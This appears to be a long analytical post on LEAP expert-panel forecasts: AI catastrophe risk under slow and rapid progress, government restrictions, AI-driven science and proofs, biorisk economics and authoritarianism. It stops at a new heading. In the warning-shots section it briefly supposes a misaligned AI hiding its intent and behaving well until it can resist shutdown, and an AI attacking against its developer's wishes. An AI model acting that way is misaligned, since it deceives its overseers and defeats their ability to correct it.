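The LEAP panel includes many specialists who put the risk from AI at a few per cent. In the ninth wave of its surveys, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, and how likely that would be if AI progress up to 2030 was slow or rapid. The answers give a rough idea of how much disagreement about the danger could come from different expectations about how fast AI will progress.

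### Catastrophe with slow and rapid progress

The table compares the two scenarios with the median expert's forecasts made without assumptions about progress. Those forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Median expert's probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
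| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2030, the risk is more than 12 times as high with rapid progress as with slow. The institute describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100.

Assuming no catastrophe before 2050, the median forecasts imply a risk between 2050 and 2100 of about 1% in the slow world and 5.3% in the rapid one. If slow progress only postponed the danger, the ratio of rapid-world to slow-world risk should keep falling later in the century as AI in the slow world caught up, but the medians don't fit that pattern after 2050. The typical expert therefore seems to think either that a slow start means slow progress for a long time, or that a society with more time to prepare ends up safer.

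The written rationales give some support to the second explanation. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk to a fifth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out the known flaw that conditional forecasts don't isolate what an event would cause, which is usually what people want to know. For example, rapid progress may be more likely when companies race each other and governments leave them alone, and those conditions could themselves be dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that the comparison partly identifies the extra risk from rapid progress.

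Speed made much less difference to forecasts of ordinary crime. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion, or 52% more, with rapid progress. Many respondents expected deepfakes and personalised messages to make fraud more common, and those with high forecasts thought defenders would struggle to protect old systems and careless users. It is reasonable for the probability of a global catastrophe to depend more on how capable AI becomes, because a catastrophe requires something that has never happened, while cybercrime is already a familiar problem.

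### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. The institute also divided each respondent's estimate of AI risk by their estimate of total risk. The median share was about 67% with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress.

These figures suggest that the typical expert doesn't expect faster AI progress to change the other risks much. Subtracting the median AI risk from the median total, which gives only a rough estimate, leaves 5 percentage points for other causes in the rapid world. It also leaves 5 points with no assumption about progress (10% for any cause minus 5% for AI), and a little under 5 in the slow world, where a 2% risk from AI makes up 30% of the total.

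Forecasters who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a disaster without it. Those who attributed a small share to AI thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own.

Part of this disagreement may be about labels. If an AI system fed false warnings to a nuclear command and a war followed, one person might count this as an AI catastrophe and another as a nuclear one, even if they agreed about how likely it was. The survey asked about catastrophes that AI directly causes, but "directly" allows both readings. Estimates of the total risk from any cause avoid this problem, and their median still rises from 10% with no assumption about the speed of progress to 15% with rapid progress.

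### How the scenarios combine

If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a 25% chance of rapid progress would reproduce the median forecast for 2050 as a weighted average:

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%

The same calculation gives rapid progress a weight of about 24% for the 2030 forecasts and 37.5% for the 2100 forecasts. But the chance of rapid progress before 2030 can't depend on the deadline in a question about catastrophe, so no one person could consistently hold all these weights.

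One reason is that medians needn't combine in this way. Imagine three forecasters with the following views.

| Forecaster | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Chance of rapid progress | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | 90% | 4.6% |
| B | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 0.65% |
| C | 4% | 10% | 50% | 7% |

Each forecaster's answers are consistent with one another, but the group's median answers are not. The median risk is 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, and the median chance of rapid progress is 50%. Combining these would give an overall risk of 3%, but the median forecast of overall risk is 4.6%.

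The two-way calculation ignores the panel's moderate scenario. In the 2026 survey of economic forecasts by Karger and colleagues, this was a world where AI could run semi-autonomous research laboratories. Economists gave it a 47% chance, rapid progress 14% and slow progress 39%. If the typical LEAP expert used these weights, hypothetical moderate-scenario risks of about 0.3% by 2030, 1.9% by 2050 and 6% by 2100 would reproduce all three overall medians. These risks fall between the slow and rapid forecasts, so the panel's answers can be consistent even if experts give rapid progress less than a quarter of the weight.

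An earlier LEAP result of 23% for rapid progress is not direct support for the figure of a quarter, because it measures the share of panellists expected to choose that scenario, not its probability. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out, the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" sees no chance that a majority will. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute later corrected its description of the 23%.

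The same critic called the slowest scenario "extremely aggressive". In the economic survey, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), it included AI that writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, does half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unloads dishwashers in some homes. Murphy and colleagues nevertheless described slow progress as a plateau close to current abilities. The 2% risk by 2100 in this scenario is therefore not an estimate of the risk if AI stopped improving today. Forecasters who expect even less progress have no scenario that matches their view.

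### How much disagreement speed can explain

Suppose two people accept the panel's medians for 2100, which are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. One gives rapid progress a 50% chance and the other gives it 5%, and for simplicity both expect slow progress otherwise. Their overall forecasts are 6% and 2.4%, so the first is 2.5 times the second. If one were certain of rapid progress and the other of slow progress, their forecasts would still differ only fivefold.

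Real forecasts often differ by more. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters', and individual answers varied far more than the medians. In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group's median for an AI disaster killing over 60% of humanity was 32 times the sceptics'. If everyone shared the typical LEAP expert's view of the two scenarios, disagreement about the speed of AI progress before 2030 couldn't produce gaps this large. So people must also disagree about how dangerous AI would be at a given level of ability, or about what happens after 2030. Karger and colleagues likewise traced disagreement about AI's economic effects mainly to beliefs about what highly capable AI would do.

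Speed could matter more to some forecasters than the fivefold figure suggests, because the panel's medians would hide a forecaster who saw a hundredfold difference between the scenarios. The scenarios also don't specify progress after 2030, so different expectations about it would look like disagreement about the danger.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading AI models. The median probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are slightly above the human experts' forecasts for the rapid scenario, although the models' forecasts didn't assume rapid progress. The models may be predicting faster progress than the experts do, or a greater risk at any speed. Their individual forecasts for 2050 varied fivefold,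 from 1.5% to 7.5%.

The dashboard has its own test of how faster progress affects forecasts of risk. Each model forecast the best score that any AI would have six months later on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability. It then assumed that the score would be at the 75th percentile of its forecast, a level it gave AI a one-in-four chance of beating. Across the four models, this raised the typical forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by 42%. That score would be only a modest surprise over a short period, so the result doesn't contradict the much larger effect that the experts expected from rapid progress up to 2030. The result may also be unreliable, because Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in an earlier test by the institute.

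### The speed the panel expects

Leaders of the main AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Murphy and colleagues. Most of the LEAP experts expect it later. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert's central date for AGI was 2050, assuming the panel agrees this century that AGI exists. On the same assumption, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance of agreement lowers these to about 20% and 60%.

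These dates are another reason to doubt that the typical expert gives rapid progress by 2030 a 25% chance. The rapid scenario includes physical work, while AGI requires only mental work, so it would be odd for the same expert to give AGI only a 20% chance by 2039. The two forecasts aren't strictly inconsistent, because the AGI question has a cost limit and depends on panellists agreeing, but a lower probability of rapid progress would fit the AGI forecast better.

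The panel's expectations rose between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. In both periods, respondents used the Technological Richter Scale to forecast AI's impact by 2040. The statistician Nate Silver devised the scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. It places credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

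| Average expected level among people who answered both times | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the average does not show. Among those who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters moved further, from favouring level 7 to favouring level 8, which brought them closer to the experts. In the 2026 survey, experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10.

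At least one measure was already moving faster than many respondents expected. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When the eighth wave began, the best model could do tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

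This result also weakens the complaint that the slow scenario assumed too much progress, at least in programming. But performance on software tasks is little evidence about robotics, and the rapid scenario requires advances in both. Someone could reasonably expect fast progress in programming without thinking rapid progress across all kinds of work is much more likely.

### Smaller disasters as warnings

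Forecasters in the ninth wave disagreed about whether AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into requiring protective measures. Others feared that AI would advance too quickly for laws and institutions to keep up.

The median expert gave a 62% chance to a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave it 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

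The public was less optimistic about AI in general than experts and superforecasters were. In the eighth wave, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. People who expect AI to become more powerful can expect both greater benefits and more accidents without contradiction.

For the optimists to be right, the warning must come early enough. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would come by 2031, and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the median expert's 62% chance that it happens gives roughly a 16% chance of a disaster by 2031 and a 31% chance by 2035. If AI matches the best humans by 2030, it will therefore probably do so before any disaster of this scale. Rapid progress may make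 an early disaster more likely, but these forecasts were not conditional on rapid progress.

Governments must also learn the right lesson from a disaster caused by AI. Respondents most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. If an AI error caused a blackout that killed 50 people, governments might tighten the rules for software in power stations but do nothing to stop a developer from training a misaligned model. A cyberattack that an AI system carried out against its developer's wishes would be a much better warning of misalignment.

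Some dangerous systems might never cause a small incident that serves as a warning. A misaligned AI that expected people to shut it down would have a reason to behave well until it could resist them. The optimists' argument is stronger for accidents and misuse, where there is no reason to expect small incidents to happen only once large ones are possible.

Even a timely response may be only partly effective. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study led by MIT FutureTech, a research group, in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. They thought 18 of these had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, with catastrophe defined much more broadly than in LEAP. If cost-effective precautions were taken, they thought only five would remain above 10%, but all 24 would stay above 5%. These lower estimates are opinions about how well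 precautions would work if people adopted them, not about whether people will.

### Government action in 2026

Governments could also act before a disaster. The panel forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

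Forecasters disagreed about when governments would first restrict AI, and both sides cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Those who expected an early restriction took the decision as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in. They thought the first restriction might come under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, whose powers were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction thought governments would have less reason to act if companies restrained themselves. They also argued that governments usually regulate how people use a technology and rarely stop its release.

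On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive ordering the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the directive didn't meet the terms of the question because Anthropic had already released both models.

The directive is evidence against the view that governments will do nothing until many people have died. The US government acted when a disaster of the size in the panel's question was only a forecast, and it used an existing power, so it didn't need a new law. If officials can do this again, the time it takes to pass AI legislation may be a poor guide to how quickly they can respond.

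It is much weaker evidence that they would prevent a catastrophe. The order came after release, as forecasters who expected late restrictions would have predicted. It restricted access by nationality, which might keep a model from a foreign attacker but wouldn't make the model safer. It also did not end development of either company's most capable systems or their successors. By September, the Forecasting Research Institute was using Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in its risk dashboard.

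The answer to the forecasting question would be "no" even if governments suspended access to many models after release, as the United States did in June, but "yes" if they delayed one model in one country for a few weeks. The 50% forecast therefore probably understates the chance of some government action by 2030, and overstates the chance of action strong enough to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

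## Whether AI will speed up science, and whether faster science makes people safer

The LEAP experts thought rapid AI progress would be more dangerous than slow progress, but they also expected it to do more good, mainly through science and medicine. How much more good it does depends on what limits research. Some forecasters expect AI to automate most research, including AI research, so that each advance brings the next one sooner. Others think experiments, clinical trials, regulators and slow adoption limit the pace of research, and that smarter software will do little to speed them up.

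Safety is a further question, because the biology that helps a company design a vaccine may also help a terrorist design a virus.

Few people doubt that scientists will use AI. The median expert in LEAP's second wave expected AI to feature in 25% to 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine in 2030, up from about 3% in 2022. But scientists can use AI in a paper without finishing it sooner, so these forecasts are weak evidence about whether AI will speed up science.

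### How slow steps limit the gain from fast ones

Suppose researchers spend five months of a ten-month project reading, analysing data and writing, and the other five waiting for an experiment. If AI makes the reading, analysis and writing ten times faster, that work takes about two weeks and the whole project takes 5.5 months, which is only about 1.8 times faster.

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share f of the original time k times faster, then:

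overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If an experiment takes up five months of a ten-month project, AI that did everything else instantly could only double the project's speed. To make the project ten times faster, AI would have to eliminate nine of the ten months.

Forecasters who expect faster progress can answer that f isn't fixed. AI might replace some experiments with simulations, or choose experiments better so that researchers need fewer. Output can also rise even if nothing finishes sooner. If a company tests ten drugs a year and one works, an AI that picks better candidates might raise the number that work to two. Each trial would take as long as before, but the company would produce twice as many drugs once the first of these trials had finished.

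This answer is weaker when physical work is the slow step. In LEAP's second wave, the median expert predicted that half of the panel's experts would consider AI's limits in the physical world serious in 2030, and that 30% would say the same of shallow reasoning. A roboticist on the panel attributed the physical limits to a severe shortage of training data. Other respondents cited self-driving cars as proof that machines can already operate in real surroundings.

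### Research on AI itself

Slow steps could also hold back recursive self-improvement. If a new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation halves the time needed for the next, the generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of them would fit into two years. But if six of the first 12 months go on training runs and tests that better AI can't shorten, only the remaining time halves. The generations then take 12, 9, 7.5 and 6.75 months, and they keep getting shorter but never take less than six.

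LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, covered this feedback loop. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, or about 17% a year. The computing power available for AI research could grow much faster, because chips improve and AI can take a larger share of the capacity. But if researchers need large experiments to make progress, slow construction could still hold them back.

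Other answers in the fourth wave suggest that most experts did not expect AI to replace the staff of AI companies soon. The median expert thought the leading companies would be worth $20 million per employee at the end of 2030, about 40% more than in 2025. But the median expert also gave a 50% chance that at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2032. Companies that small would probably need AI to do most of the work.

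One of the wave's forecasts about programming soon looked too low. The median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

The jump in ability was smaller than this makes it look. According to a note under the institute's post, the set contained 15 problems. The four previous leaders had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Competition problems also come with tests that show immediately whether an answer is right, whereas a researcher may have to train a large model to find out whether a new training method works. A high score on the benchmark therefore isn't enough to tell how quickly AI can improve AI.

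### The Millennium Prize Problems

AI should face the fewest delays in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. In August and September 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave a chance of at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

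Experts with high forecasts cited AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a statement by the head of DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. They also argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answers. Sceptics replied that gifted teenagers solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a career, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. Several sceptics thought the rest would need new concepts, which they didn't expect existing kinds of AI to produce.

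The first big claim came a year later, on 8 September 2026, in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. An unreleased OpenAI system produced a proof that it can, because its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof together. Another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument.

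The proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute states the problem in four versions, and OpenAI says it has proved the two that permit such a force, as Mint reports in *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* Proving any one version would be enough. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the Lean check as a reason for confidence, but its verdict still depends on further scrutiny. When International Business Times covered the announcement in September, nobody outside OpenAI had verified the proof.

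A second problem was solved later that year, with much stronger confirmation. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is a Lean program of 17 million lines, too long for anyone to read.

Software can show that such a proof is valid, but people must make sure that it proves the right statement. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities explain how they did both within a day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of established mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs accepted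 the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a 79-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations. They claim that a flow can break down with no outside force. Five days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends. It also reported that nobody outside the two teams had confirmed that either November proof addresses the right problem. Someone outside the teams had in fact already confirmed this for the Riemann hypothesis proof, but no outside check had appeared for the new Navier–Stokes result.

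AI has almost certainly helped to solve a Millennium problem, 14 months after a survey in which the typical expert gave this a 10% chance of happening by 2027. One surprise can't show that 10% was unreasonable, but it is some evidence for the higher forecasts over the lower ones. A quarter of the experts gave 3% or less and another quarter gave 20% or more, and the result was nearly seven times as likely under a 20% forecast as under a 3% one.

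The forecasting question may stay open for years after a solution appears. The Clay institute considers awarding a prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Many sceptics on the panel gave these rules as a reason for their low forecasts for 2027 and 2030. If the question depends on the rules, the sceptics may be right about 2027 even if they are wrong about what AI could do. The only previous award came more than seven years after the solution, and a similar wait would run past 2030.

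The proof was partly Alpöge's work. He chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which he hasn't mastered. This makes the sceptics' claim that AI could only apply known techniques look much weaker, though the claim would be easier to judge if someone could explain the proof.

Understanding may now be the slow step in mathematics. Mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis and had built a large body of work on it. They wanted a proof for the new ideas it would bring, which they don't have yet. The economist Filipe Campante argues in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* that knowledge is of little use until people understand it well enough to apply it, so experts who can explain what AI has found will become more valuable. His argument assumes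 that people will apply the results. If other AI systems could build on a proof that nobody understands, research might continue without anyone explaining the proof.

Other sciences have nothing like Lean, which is a more basic problem. No program can certify that a new drug is safe, so the speed of these results is a poor guide to how fast medicine will advance.

### New drugs

The median LEAP expert expected drugs discovered with recent AI methods to bring in 1.6% of sales from newly approved American drugs in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. The median for 2040 was 45% among superforecasters, who are usually a little more cautious than experts about AI, and 15% among the public.

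Experts with low forecasts started from how long drug approval takes. One wrote that a drug typically takes more than ten years to get approved, and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started the last stage of trials, which was true at the time. On that schedule, most drugs approved just before 2040 will have been discovered by about 2030. An AI system that became very good at drug discovery in 2035 would hardly affect the forecast unless trials also became faster.

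The optimists thought that simulations of how a drug behaves in the body, or looser regulation, could speed up trials. They pointed out that regulators can authorise drugs much faster in an emergency, and that AI-discovered drugs had done unusually well in the first stage of trials, which mainly tests safety. Sceptics answered that the early candidates had only ordinary success rates in the second stage, where researchers begin to learn whether a drug works. If that pattern holds, AI is finding safer molecules without getting much better at finding effective ones.

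Some of the spread has other causes. A few very successful drugs can dominate sales, so one AI-discovered blockbuster could produce a high share, while many new treatments for rare diseases might barely raise it. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as an AI-discovered drug. If every company uses AI by 2040, nearly every new drug might count, even if drugs arrive no faster than today.

### Why discovery may outrun delivery

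LEAP's tenth wave, in June and July 2026, included forecasts of American life expectancy and of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how the median expert expected both to change.

| Median expert forecast | 2023 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from the three diseases in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
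| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Deaths would fall by about 1.5% a year in the slow scenario and nearly 6% a year in the rapid one. Superforecasters and the public expected smaller differences between the scenarios. As with the panel's forecasts of catastrophe, AI may not explain all of the difference between scenarios.

Many respondents doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, malaria and HIV in the near term. Doctors can already cure the first two and control HIV. People still die of these diseases because they are poor and their health systems don't reach them in time, and a better drug would depend on the same health systems. A vaccine that gave lasting protection after one dose would be easier to deliver, but somebody would still have to pay for and distribute it.

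Other forecasters thought AI might save lives by making poor countries richer. The panel's economic forecasts give this limited support. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050, more than double their recent rate, and developing economies to grow close to 6%, about their average in the 2000s. Some respondents feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, so poor workers could no longer use it to move into better jobs.

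The life expectancy forecasts are less dramatic when compared with past gains. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. A rise of 16 years over the next 77 would be about a quarter faster, and the slow scenario implies less than half the earlier pace. Further gains are harder, though, because fewer children now die, and preventing a child's death adds the most years. Many respondents expected richer Americans to benefit more. Optimists noted that people in Monaco and San Marino already live longer, so the United States could gain several years without any new discoveries.

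### When new knowledge also helps attackers

Slow delivery delays the benefits of science more than its dangers. A terrorist can use a new way of engineering viruses as soon as someone in a leading country develops it, and the resulting pandemic would cross borders by itself. Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, built this difference into an economic model in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) to find out when making science faster does more harm than good.

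He compares the world as it is with one where all science stops for a year. The pause leaves future people somewhat poorer and less healthy. It also delays by a year the start of what he calls the "time of perils", when small groups become able to engineer much deadlier viruses.

A simplified version involves a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild, each of whose lives has value U. The dangerous period begins at the child's birth, and in each year of it people face an extra chance d of dying in an engineered pandemic. One more year of science adds a year of danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2dU. The benefits take so long to arrive that only the grandchild enjoys them. If science improves the grandchild's life by a proportion x through income and y through health, it is worth having when:

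2dU < (x + y)U

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises future incomes by 0.25%, which makes life about 0.125% better. Before the pandemic, world life expectancy rose by about a third of a year annually, and he attributes 56% of that rise to science, which adds 0.261% to the length of a life. The break-even risk is half the sum of the two benefits, or about 0.19% a year.

The full model covers everyone alive now and later. It includes a 2% chance each year that the world changes too much for past trends to be a useful guide. In Clancy's preferred version, the break-even risk is 0.12% a year. Without the new dangers, he finds that an average dollar spent on science does roughly 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

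### Why the answer depends on whose forecasts are used

Clancy estimated the actual risk using the 2022 tournament, where participants forecast the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. For deadlier pandemics, he used the survey that followed the tournament.

He converted these answers into yearly risks. He adjusted for the possibility that some forecasters gave a pandemic a low probability only because they expected AI to transform the world first. He then looked for a pattern in which the risk jumps at some date and stays high, and which fits the forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The jump came in about 2037 or 2038 for both groups. He also assumed that a pandemic that kills between 1% and 10% of people kills 2% on average, and that a worse one, short of extinction, kills 20%.

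| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity, by 2100 | 3.62% | 8.14% |
| Extra yearly risk of death per person in the dangerous period | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly risk of human extinction in the dangerous period | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |

The superforecasters' answers imply an extra risk of death equivalent to adding a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 was in 2021 every 48 years. The experts' answers imply one every two and a half years, which is still only about a third of the break-even risk. If engineered pandemics could kill many people but never end civilisation, faster science would be worth having on either group's forecasts.

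Extinction changes the result because it also prevents every later generation from existing. In one version of the model, using the experts' forecasts, faster science does more harm than good if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of the world's present welfare. Someone who expects civilisation to last for thousands of years would easily value it that highly. On Clancy's figures, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk is about 140 times lower. If the threshold rises in proportion, they should oppose faster science only if they value the future at more than roughly 14,000 years of present welfare.

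The experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill 1% of humanity by 2100 differed by a factor of only 2.6. For natural pathogens the factor was 2.2, so part of the experts' pessimism seems to be about pandemics in general rather than new biology. The two groups disagreed much more about the worst outcomes, which determine the result of Clancy's model. By his count, the tournament had only 14 biosecurity experts, and he regards the forecasts as weak evidence that a more dangerous period is coming at all. He leans towards the superforecasters, though he says he lacks the expertise to judge between the groups.

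Faster science might also end the dangerous period sooner. Suppose that at today's pace deadly engineered viruses become possible in 15 years and good defences are in place everywhere in 45, which leaves 30 years of danger. If everything went 1.5 times faster, the danger would begin in 10 years and end in 30, so it would last only 20. But if 36 of the 45 years go on trials, building factories and distribution, and these can't be sped up, the danger would begin in 10 years, end in 42 and last 32. Forecasters who expect discovery to speed up more than these later steps therefore have a reason to fear faster science, even if they think it will eventually make people safe.

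Speeding up only the defences would avoid this problem, but the mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful technology are too closely related for anyone to separate them for more than a few years. Clancy thinks a few years could be valuable if AI is about to provide new defences.

His results don't carry over directly to science that AI has made much faster. His model leaves out dangers from AI itself, and it estimates the benefits of science from past trends, which he says would no longer apply after changes such as transformative AI. A forecaster who expects AI to make research ten times faster would need new estimates of both the benefits and the risks, rather than just comparing the new danger with a break-even risk of 0.12%.

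## Forecasts of authoritarian government under slow and rapid AI progress

Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, LEAP's median expert expected the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) to class about two of the ten largest economies as authoritarian by 2040, the same number as today. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster agreed. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that four or more would be classed as authoritarian, and a 5% chance that five or more would be.

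These figures show less about AI's effect than they seem to, because "about two" is a central estimate and 25% is the chance of an unusually high count. A forecaster who gave four or more a 20% chance regardless of how fast AI progressed could still have a central estimate of two. The central estimate for slow progress is probably also close to two. In the 2026 economic survey, economists gave slow and moderate progress a combined 86% chance. If LEAP's experts hold similar views, their forecasts that don't assume a particular pace of AI progress mostly reflect slow or moderate progress.

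Respondents who forecast high counts argued that rapid progress would strengthen tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. They also expected it to widen the range of political outcomes, mostly towards less democratic ones. This skew is partly arithmetic, because the count can fall by only two but can rise by eight. Greater uncertainty therefore tends to make a high count more likely, even if AI helps democracy as often as it harms it.

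### What the percentages imply about individual countries

If China and Russia stay in the authoritarian category and in the top ten, a count of four means that two of the other eight countries have joined them. These are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. Suppose each has an independent 12% chance of becoming authoritarian by 2040:

P(none) = 0.88⁸ ≈ 36%

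P(exactly one) = 8 × 0.12 × 0.88⁷ ≈ 39%

P(two or more) = 1 − 0.36 − 0.39 ≈ 25%

The chance of three or more is about 6%, so this simple model comes close to both of the panel's figures. But it gives a 64% chance that at least one of the eight becomes authoritarian. A forecaster who believed that 64% figure would have a central estimate of three for the rapid scenario.

The assumption that countries become authoritarian independently of each other is hard to defend, because a technology that helped one government escape accountability to its voters would soon be available to others. The table compares the simple model with two in which countries can become authoritarian together. All the inputs are invented, and were chosen to give about a 25% chance that two or more countries become authoritarian.

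| Assumption about the eight democracies | At least one falls | Two or more | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 12% chance | 64% | 25% | 6% |
| There is a 30% chance of conditions in which each country has a 35% chance of falling; otherwise none falls | 29% | 25% | 17% |
| Two vulnerable countries have a 24% chance of falling together and otherwise both survive; each of the other six has an independent 3.5% chance | 39% | 25% | 5% |

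A danger that threatened all eight countries equally would often bring down three or more, so it doesn't fit well with the panel's 5%. The panel's answers fit better if two countries are in danger from the same cause and the rest are fairly safe. Individual experts may not hold this view, since the 25% and the 5% are medians of separate answers and may come from different experts.

A forecaster who holds both figures must also accept an average risk of at least about 7% across the eight countries, however their fates are connected. The expected number of countries that fall is the chance of at least one falling, plus the chance of at least two, plus the chance of at least three, and so on. The first chance can't be smaller than the second, so the total is at least 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.55 countries, which is about 7% of eight.

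### What the count leaves out

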